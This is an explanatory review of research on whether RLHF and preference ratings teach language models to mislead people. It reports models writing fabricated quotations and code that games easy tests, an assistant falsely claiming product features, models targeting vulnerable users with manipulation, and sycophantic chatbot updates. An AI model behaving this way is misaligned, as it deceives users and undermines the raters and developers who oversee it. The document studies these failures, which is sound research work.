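- **Training reward:** an automatic score that stands in for the human rating, such as a reward model's.

The training reward may have the same weaknesses as human judgment, so a model that learns to exploit the reward may also mislead people. If so, training should raise human ratings without a matching gain in correctness. Misleading people is harder than fooling a reward model, because the model never receives feedback from the people who judge it later.

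The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded Deepseek-Coder 7B when its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had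 a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's, close to the 0.63 between two raters.

The raters were more skilled and better motivated than most crowd workers. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly or cheated during practice. The 35 remaining readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 remaining programmers were students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage on screen, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes, could run the code on their own tests, and earned up to $9. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

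### More approval for wrong answers

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates cover the same questions.

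The other figures show where the extra approval went. A rater makes an error by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so the change in the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved is

(change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2

For the Chatbot Arena reward, this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points, so nearly all of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. The same is true of programming if correctness stayed level. With the task-specific reward, the figures imply that raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and they ended up doing worse than chance.

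The readers were only slightly better than chance to begin with. At an ordinary reading speed, they could get through about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so they could look for a relevant paragraph but not read the whole text. The experiment therefore tested people who could hardly check an answer. The programmers were better at the start, but their false positive rate still rose by 18 points.

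Each false positive rate seems to rest on about 100 questions. A rough calculation that treats every verdict as independent gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 37 points for the 23.5-point increase with the Chatbot Arena reward, and 5 to 32 points for the increase in programming. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance probably does not explain all of it. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. Raters also seem to have tried as hard with the trained model, since readers used their full three minutes for both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540).

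### How the wrong answers persuaded

Hosking and colleagues linked RLHF to a more assertive tone, but tone does not seem to explain these results. In one published example, about open-access journals, which are free to read, the answers from before and after training both began with "I think Answer B is right". The initial model then gave a vague argument about publishers' costs, while the trained model gave what looked like quotations, full of figures about national economies and research spending. The rater agreed with the trained model and cited the "statistics in the article", which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.

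Both models invented evidence, but the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The initial model also contradicted itself, in one case defending answer A and then choosing B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical faults harder to spot. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked the quotation.

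Training made the programs more persuasive by making them harder to read, which has little to do with fluency. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. In one problem, the initial model put its mistake in a short, clearly named function where a rater could easily find it. The trained model's program had no such function, so the rater relied on tests, and the program passed every test the rater wrote. But it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program. The training reward depended on two easy tests, and the model had apparently learned to write code that passes easy tests, including ones it had not seen.

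Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward, then had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. How convincing RLHF makes wrong answers therefore depends on what it rewards. But because the control replaced an imperfect reward with a perfect one, it can't identify which imperfection was responsible. It could have been human bias that the reward model learned, or something else about how the researchers set up that model.

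### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that the result came from the experiment's set-up. They had planned to build on the experiment and found problems with the set-up when they ran its code.

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones or right answers from plausible wrong ones. The model being trained also lacked most of the story, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened version contained too little to answer the question in about 86% to 89% of cases.

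A model in this position can learn to argue well but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original researchers' model chose B in 88.5% of cases even before RLHF. Always choosing one letter gives the right answer about half the time, which may be why correctness stayed near 50%.

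They then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with three changes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts. They also wrote new prompts that asked the model to reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions for judging. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%.

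To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories from the reward model's input and shortened them again for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these two separately.

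Their definition of the problem is also narrower than the original. They count training as a failure if the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval that rises without a matching gain in accuracy, and in their experiment accuracy fell only slightly. A model that stays near chance while the reward for its arguments rises could still be learning to mislead.

The critique covers one of the three settings and includes no human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected training also makes wrong answers more convincing. It might do so even if it makes answers much more accurate. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Wrong answers that people approved would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, even though people would be worse at recognising wrong answers.

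The flaws were milder in programming. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues suspect this explains part of the result but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

### The reply, and what the experiment still supports

Wen and colleagues reply that they left the article out of the reward model's input by design, to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They add that popular training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They did not instruct the models to deceive people or reward them for doing so. They describe the work as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects.

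Comparing a reward model without the text to hurried people is reasonable up to a point, but even a hurried rater can search the text for a quotation, as the 35 readers could. Without the text, the model detects almost none of the invented quotations, which puts it well below the break-even rate at which raters' mistakes begin to favour wrong answers. Raters in the earlier study that inspired the design also lacked the full story, but they had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

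The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which describes the training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". A table in the paper's appendix omits the story from the reward models' listed inputs, but it also omits it from those of the model being trained, which did receive part of the story. Readers could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

The critique leaves the measurements of human judgement largely unaffected. Raters who did not know which model they were judging approved many more wrong answers after the models were trained. Faults in the training code cannot explain this increase, because the raters judged the answers that the models actually wrote. The result also shows that a model can learn to mislead people from an automatic reward alone.

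The experiment does not show that ordinary mistakes by human raters caused the change. In the reading task, the reward could not depend on the story, which is enough to explain the change. In the programming task, the reward came from a rule the researchers wrote, and no human ratings were used in training. The rise of 18 to 24 points is therefore not a measure of RLHF's effect in commercial chatbots. It is better evidence about cases where the person or program giving the reward has no access to the facts, such as when an AI agent works out of the rater's sight. The models were also small and date from 2023.

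### Models that had the facts

Because the reading model lacked the story, its false answers may have been guesses. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the model had the relevant information and the user did not. Their AI shopping assistant helped users who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone, but could see only the prices of three products. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product didn't, or left this unspecified. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, using a language model to classify the assistant's claims.

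| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before RLHF, the assistant's claim that the product had the feature matched its information about 73% of the time (87.5 out of 120.2). After RLHF, the claim matched only 39% of the time, little better than the 33% expected if the assistant always made it.

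Liang and colleagues also tested the model's knowledge of the products with multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities it gave to the answers as a measure of what it had understood. RLHF affected this measure much less than it affected how closely the model's claims matched the facts. The model had therefore not become confused about the products, and RLHF had made it less honest as well as less accurate.

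This result avoids the main objection to the reading experiment, since the assistant had a true answer available and still gave a false one. But the users could not check its claims, and the training rewarded their satisfaction before they could discover the truth. A buyer who rated the assistant after trying to use 5G would have rated it differently. The study also measured only how often the assistant made false claims, not how convincing each one was.

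A judge can have all the relevant information and still be too weak to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a newer and larger model on the approval of a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The experiment used no human raters, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in people.

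### Paid raters and users' clicks

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that models in real products have misled people as a result. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators. A paid rater follows instructions and judges a stranger's question, and the developer can audit the work. A user who clicks a thumbs-up has no instructions and may just be showing that they liked the answer. Users often know more than a rater about their own situation, but they also have more reason to prefer an answer that is comforting but false.

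Training on user feedback can also lead a model to treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a paid rater reading 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a vulnerable user. Real users may give weaker or less consistent signals than simulated ones, so the study does not show how often this happens in practice.

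The clearest commercial case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

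Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

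The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had become a training reward, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks would do well in it. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

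This episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about factual errors. OpenAI did not report whether the updated model made more false statements or whether users believed them more readily. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unknown how much the thumbs reward alone contributed.

### Persuasion and accuracy

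If approval teaches models to persuade, it matters whether persuasive models are also less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A language model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

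Hackenburg and colleagues used one method that closely resembled the use of a reward model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning to train the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

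| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Selecting for persuasion therefore lowered accuracy, but only slightly. The drop between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. They are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so there is no way to tell whether training on human approval caused the drop.

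Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. An instruction to invent information made a model less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The total number was the best predictor of persuasion, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Models that made more claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. The average condition had 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16.0% of them inaccurate, while the most persuasive conditions had 22.1, with 29.7% inaccurate. False claims therefore rose from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

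This resembles chatbot raters' preference for detailed, well-referenced answers, but the reward here was a change in political opinion. People can change their minds without liking the chatbot, or approve an answer that changes nobody's mind. The reward model only selected among replies that the Llama models had already written. Full RLHF changes the model itself, so it could have a larger effect.

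Rewarding a model for making many claims may reduce its accuracy less when it can supply enough true ones. In a later persuasion experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. The experiment tested only one model, so it does not show that the trade-off has disappeared.

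## How far preference scores measure presentation

A critic of preference scores can go further than saying that raters make mistakes. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that human raters reward fluency, tone and apparent helpfulness, so that in RLHF truth "carries no gradient", meaning that a model gains nothing by being more accurate. The essay is philosophical and offers no new data. A more careful version of the argument can be tested:

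1. Raters miss many factual errors.
2. Presentation changes scores even when the content of the answers stays the same.
3. The effect of presentation is large compared with the effect of content.
4. Good presentation is not itself a form of helpfulness.
5. Therefore, preference scores mainly measure persuasion.

Even if raters miss many errors and layout sways them, they could still choose mostly on content. The conclusion therefore depends on how much presentation affects their choices and whether good presentation helps readers.

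### Missing errors without rewarding them

There is good evidence that raters miss errors. In ordinary answers, Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters marked about one factual error for every five that the authors found. The best objection is that such raters can still favour the more accurate model. Suppose they notice a share *d* of all errors, reject an answer if they notice an error only in that one, and otherwise choose at random. If model A makes an error in a share *a* of its answers and model B in a share *b*, A wins this share of the votes:

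½ + *d* × (*b* − *a*) / 2

If A makes errors in 20% of its answers and B in 40%, and raters notice a fifth of those errors, A wins 52% of the votes. That is a small lead for making half as many errors, but a few thousand votes would be enough to detect it. Missed errors weaken the incentive to be accurate, but they reverse it only if something else about the false answers attracts votes.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared sycophantic and truthful replies to a user who held each one. The sycophantic reply defended the misconception, in the sun example by claiming that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white. To make these replies convincing, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward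 model scored highest. One truthful reply merely disagreed, and another explained the mistake.

Five crowd workers, with no internet access, compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. When the alternative was a disagreement with no explanation, it scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time.

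The 95% figure is less damning than it looks, because "that doesn't seem right to me" gives the user no information. When the true reply included an explanation, it was usually preferred. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that learning music helps your thinking, and Sharma and colleagues concede that a few of their misconceptions may be true. On the other hand, the crowd workers did not necessarily hold these beliefs, and a user who did might be easier to persuade.

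### Presentation when the content stays the same

Experiments that hold content fixed find that presentation affects people's judgments, but not always in favor of the more impressive-looking answer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people liked added structure but disliked added length and jargon. Warren and colleagues' confidence signals raised ratings of accuracy only slightly.

Voting sites provide far more data, though there the content of the answers varies too. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two statistically. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: an answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

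P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Here σ is the logistic function, each β is a model's score, each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The regression estimates the scores and the weights together. Li and colleagues divide each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

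Length had far more weight than formatting. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the differences between answers on a common scale and give the weights from 2024 as 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation longer on that scale would win about 56% of the votes, which is worth 43 points on the usual leaderboard scale.

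The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. But Li and colleagues point out that length may accompany quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning problem shows its steps. In such cases, their method removes credit that the answer deserved.

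### Why a control for layout misses assertiveness

"It's certainly Mercury" and "It might be Mercury" are nearly the same length and have no formatting, so they barely differ on the four features that style control adjusts for. Suppose one model always uses the more assertive wording, and this wins it 55% of the votes against an equally accurate rival. Style control would leave that advantage, about 35 points, in the model's score. The "controlled" score still includes the effects of everything the four features leave out, including accuracy, flattery and assertiveness.

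A later version came closer to measuring tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and used a language model to sort each answer's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the full regression, though, the weights for tone were small (0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral) compared with 0.238 for length.

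Enthusiasm is different from assertiveness. The classifier's instructions describe a neutral tone as calm, factual and straightforward, so a flat statement that Mercury is the hottest planet would count as neutral, and a cheerful answer full of hedges would count as positive. Researchers could control for assertiveness, since language models can label it, as in Findeis and colleagues' analysis. But confident wording is justified when a model is accurate, so removing its effect would also remove some of the credit for being right.

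### A model tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena. It took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the Llama 4 Maverick they could download, but users soon noticed that the public model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that the leaderboard version did.

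Meta had said that the experimental version of Llama 4 was "optimized for conversationality". The site's operators, in a statement that Willison quotes, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers there as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that when the operators tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the operators changed them afterwards.

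The episode shows that a developer can tune a model for votes and earn a higher rank than its ordinary model does. Presentation probably accounts for part of the lead, because the experimental version fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for layout and tone. But the two versions may also have differed in content. Without counting the errors in both versions' answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether voters rewarded worse answers or equally good answers in a livelier style.

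### How presentation compares with content

The most direct comparison comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's published preference data. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, being well written or agreeing with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from those judgements:

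P(rater chooses A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. The 23 features therefore captured most of what a large model could learn from the same data.

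No single feature had a large effect. The most influential raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but in some checks authoritativeness had a larger effect. The researchers defined authoritativeness as confident, commanding or forceful wording that may lack nuance. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. The published chart, apparently ordered by effect size, lists it fifth, after agreement, authoritativeness, empathy and relevance.

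This contradicts DeVilling's claim that truth carries no gradient, but it also shows how easily other features could cancel truth's advantage. Suppose an answer wins 56% of comparisons when its only advantage is agreeing with the user, 55% when its only advantage is assertive wording, and 54% when its only advantage is being true (the last two figures are invented). A false answer that agrees with the user would then win 52% of the time against a true one that doesn't agree, and 57% if the false answer is also more assertive.

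The regression may underestimate how much truthfulness affects raters' preferences. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and it could judge tone from the text but had no answer key for the facts. Wrong labels shrink a feature's estimated weight. However, Sharma and colleagues checked its labels by hand and thought it did the task well.

A more basic objection is that a regression weight may not measure importance. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a linear model can rank two criteria in the wrong order if people's real rule is more complex than the model and some combinations of criteria are rare in the data. Suppose raters always reject a dangerous error, ignore minor ones, and otherwise choose the more assertive answer 60% of the time. If one in 20 differences in accuracy involves a dangerous error, the more accurate answer wins 52.5% of the time (0.05 × 100%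 + 0.95 × 50%). Assertiveness then looks more important than accuracy, even though these raters would never choose an answer with a dangerous error because it was more assertive.

Kitch and Shah's own method doesn't assume linearity. When applied to reviews of papers for a 2026 machine learning conference, it showed that a paper's contribution predicted the overall score far better than its soundness or presentation did. Specialists writing full reviews are very different from crowd raters, but the result shows that people don't always put style first.

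The weight on agreement also needs careful interpretation, because agreeing with a user who is right is good content. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether that claim was valid. Each margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

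| Preference data | Wins for the more agreeable answer, where the two differed | Margin when a factual claim was valid | Margin when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 59% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 59% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 52% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

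Anthropic's crowd workers favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was right than when a moral claim was wrong. Visitors to Chatbot Arena instead rewarded agreement most when the user was in the wrong about a moral or personal matter. How much raters reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging, so one dataset is not enough to measure it for preference scores in general.

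Huang and colleagues provide the best recent estimate of how much length and formatting affect the ratings of models with the same base. They had ten AI agents each post-train the same base model, then had people vote on the resulting models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Controlling for length and formatting cut the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models by 43%, from 365 points to 208.

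Some of that 43% was surely deserved, because voters could reasonably want fuller replies than the lowest-rated model gave. Its median answer was 61 tokens long, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters.

The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days of training time. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The median answer from the model that had written very short answers grew to 508 tokens. Its style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to a fixed reference model, while its benchmark progress rose by 4 points on a scale where 100 matches the reference. Across the ten models, changes in ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). The agents had also fixed real faults, such as needless refusals and unfinished answers, and benchmarks may not reward those fixes. With only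 ten models, the comparison could also have missed a moderate link.

In these data, layout, tone and agreement can each matter about as much as accuracy, and together they may matter more. This does not show that presentation outweighs content as a whole, because content also includes relevance, completeness and useful information.

### When good presentation helps

The argument's weakest point is that it also assumes good presentation is useless to the reader. Headings and bold text can show where the important material is. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which such cues in teaching materials helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Choosing between chatbots is a different task from studying, but readers don't benefit from an answer they can't find in a block of text.

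The benefit depends on whether the answer is true. Let *u* be the share of readers who understand an answer and act on it, and *t* the share of answers that are true. If a true answer is worth 1 to the reader and a false one costs *h*, the average value is

*u* × [*t* − *h* × (1 − *t*)]

Suppose that 80% of answers are true and clearer writing raises *u* from 60% to 90%. If a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, the average value rises from 0.36 to 0.54. If a false answer does five times as much harm, as bad medical advice might, the average value falls from −0.12 to −0.18. Clearer writing magnifies the average effect of the answers, whether good or bad, so whether raters should reward it depends on how often the answers are true and how much harm the false ones do, which raters often can't check.

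Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether removing the effect of presentation gives a better ranking. They analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of capability, although it should have if presentation were only a bias. Among 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The differences could be due to chance, and the index lacks some of the models that moved furthest. Still, a correlation of 0.72 makes it unlikely that votes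 mainly measure persuasion, unless more capable models also happen to be more persuasive.

Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher raw ratings, but Zilinskas and colleagues cannot tell whether this is because voters like formatting or because better models format more. Only an experiment that varies the formatting of answers with the same content could separate the two explanations.

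Results on truthfulness matter more here than results on capability, because a more capable model is not necessarily more honest. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that brought RLHF to wide attention, was better liked and more truthful in OpenAI's tests than GPT-3, the model it started from. Its training also included demonstrations written by people, so the ratings do not account for all of the improvement. Later results are mixed. Leng and colleagues' Llama model became much better at school maths during RLHF but no better at questions about popular misconceptions. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers, two of three kinds of sycophancy decreased, but some kinds increased during full reinforcement learning.

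Huang and colleagues' results were similarly mixed. After the agents had trained on votes, six of the ten models did better on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, and the largest gain was from 63.0 to 79.3. But NVIDIA's own post-trained version, which people had liked most in the first round without style control, was less honest on MASK than nine of the ten and scored below all ten on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers. Training on preferences evidently doesn't have to make a model less honest, but a high preference score doesn't indicate that a model is honest.

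### Choices that may not be preferences

Both sides of this argument assume that raters have preferences that the scores can measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. In data on harmfulness, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency was partly systematic and would not fully average out in a larger sample.

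Raters can be inconsistent about ordinary answers too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If each person had a usual favourite in every pair and picked it with a fixed probability *q*, then, ignoring ties,

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.68

which gives *q* = 0.8. On this simple model, one choice in five went against the rater's own usual preference. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons concerned how chatbots use remembered details about a user, where people may have unusually weak views. But votes are not arbitrary either. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 contests between search chatbots, the experts agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

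Unstable choices weaken the claim that preference scores measure persuasion, because some of these choices measure nothing. They may also explain part of the effect of presentation, since a rater who doesn't know which planet is hottest must still choose an answer and may have only tone or layout to go on. Adding an "I don't know" option to surveys changes the distribution of answers considerably, and it might do the same for factual comparisons.

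Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also point out that repeated questions cannot reveal when raters interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, but their average then mixes two different qualities.

### Two comparisons of a base and a post-trained model

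Suppose a post-trained model beats its base model in 52% of votes. Two invented cases show how little we can learn about honesty from this result. Both assume that researchers have prompted the base model to give complete answers, since otherwise raters might prefer the post-trained model only because its answers end. Huang and colleagues' base model did not end its answers, and it scored well on honesty because it seldom said anything coherent.

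In the first case, both models get 30 of 100 questions wrong and only their tone differs. The base model hedges 40 answers, half of which are wrong, and states the other 60 plainly. The post-trained model states all 100 plainly, and raters slightly prefer it, choosing it 52% of the time. In the second case, both models state everything plainly, but the base model gets 40 questions wrong and the post-trained model 20. Raters notice a fifth of the errors and otherwise choose at random, so by the earlier formula they again choose the post-trained model 52% of the time.

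| Measurement | Only tone differs | Only error rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the post-trained model | 52% | 52% |
| Wrong answers, base → post-trained | 30% → 30% | 40% → 20% |
| Votes after rewriting all answers in one tone | 50% | 52% |
| Votes after showing raters every error | 51% | 60% |

Checking the answers against a key shows whether raters preferred the correct ones. Rewriting the answers in the same tone shows whether tone caused the preference, and pointing out the errors to raters shows how much they value accuracy when they can see it. These tests don't show which model is more honest, because that depends on the information each model had.

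When the two models' answers differ only in tone, readers can tell the base model's hedged answers (50% right) from its plain ones (83% right), but the post-trained model's 100 answers all sound equally sure, and 70% of them are right. Researchers could ask the post-trained model each question many times. If its answers still vary on the questions that the base model hedged, that variation is a usable sign of doubt that its wording omits, and the voters have rewarded a loss of honesty. The vote could have been the same if the base model had instead hedged answers that it gave correctly every time, but the plain wording would then have been more honest.

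When only error rates differ, the win does reflect better answers, but the post-trained model may not be more honest. Researchers could reword the 40 questions that the base model got wrong and ask it again. If it answers many of them correctly, its original answers misrepresented information it had, and post-training may have made it more honest. If it gives the same wrong answers every time, they were honest mistakes, and post-training made the model more accurate rather than more honest. Even then, the post-trained model sounds certain about the 20 answers it still gets wrong.
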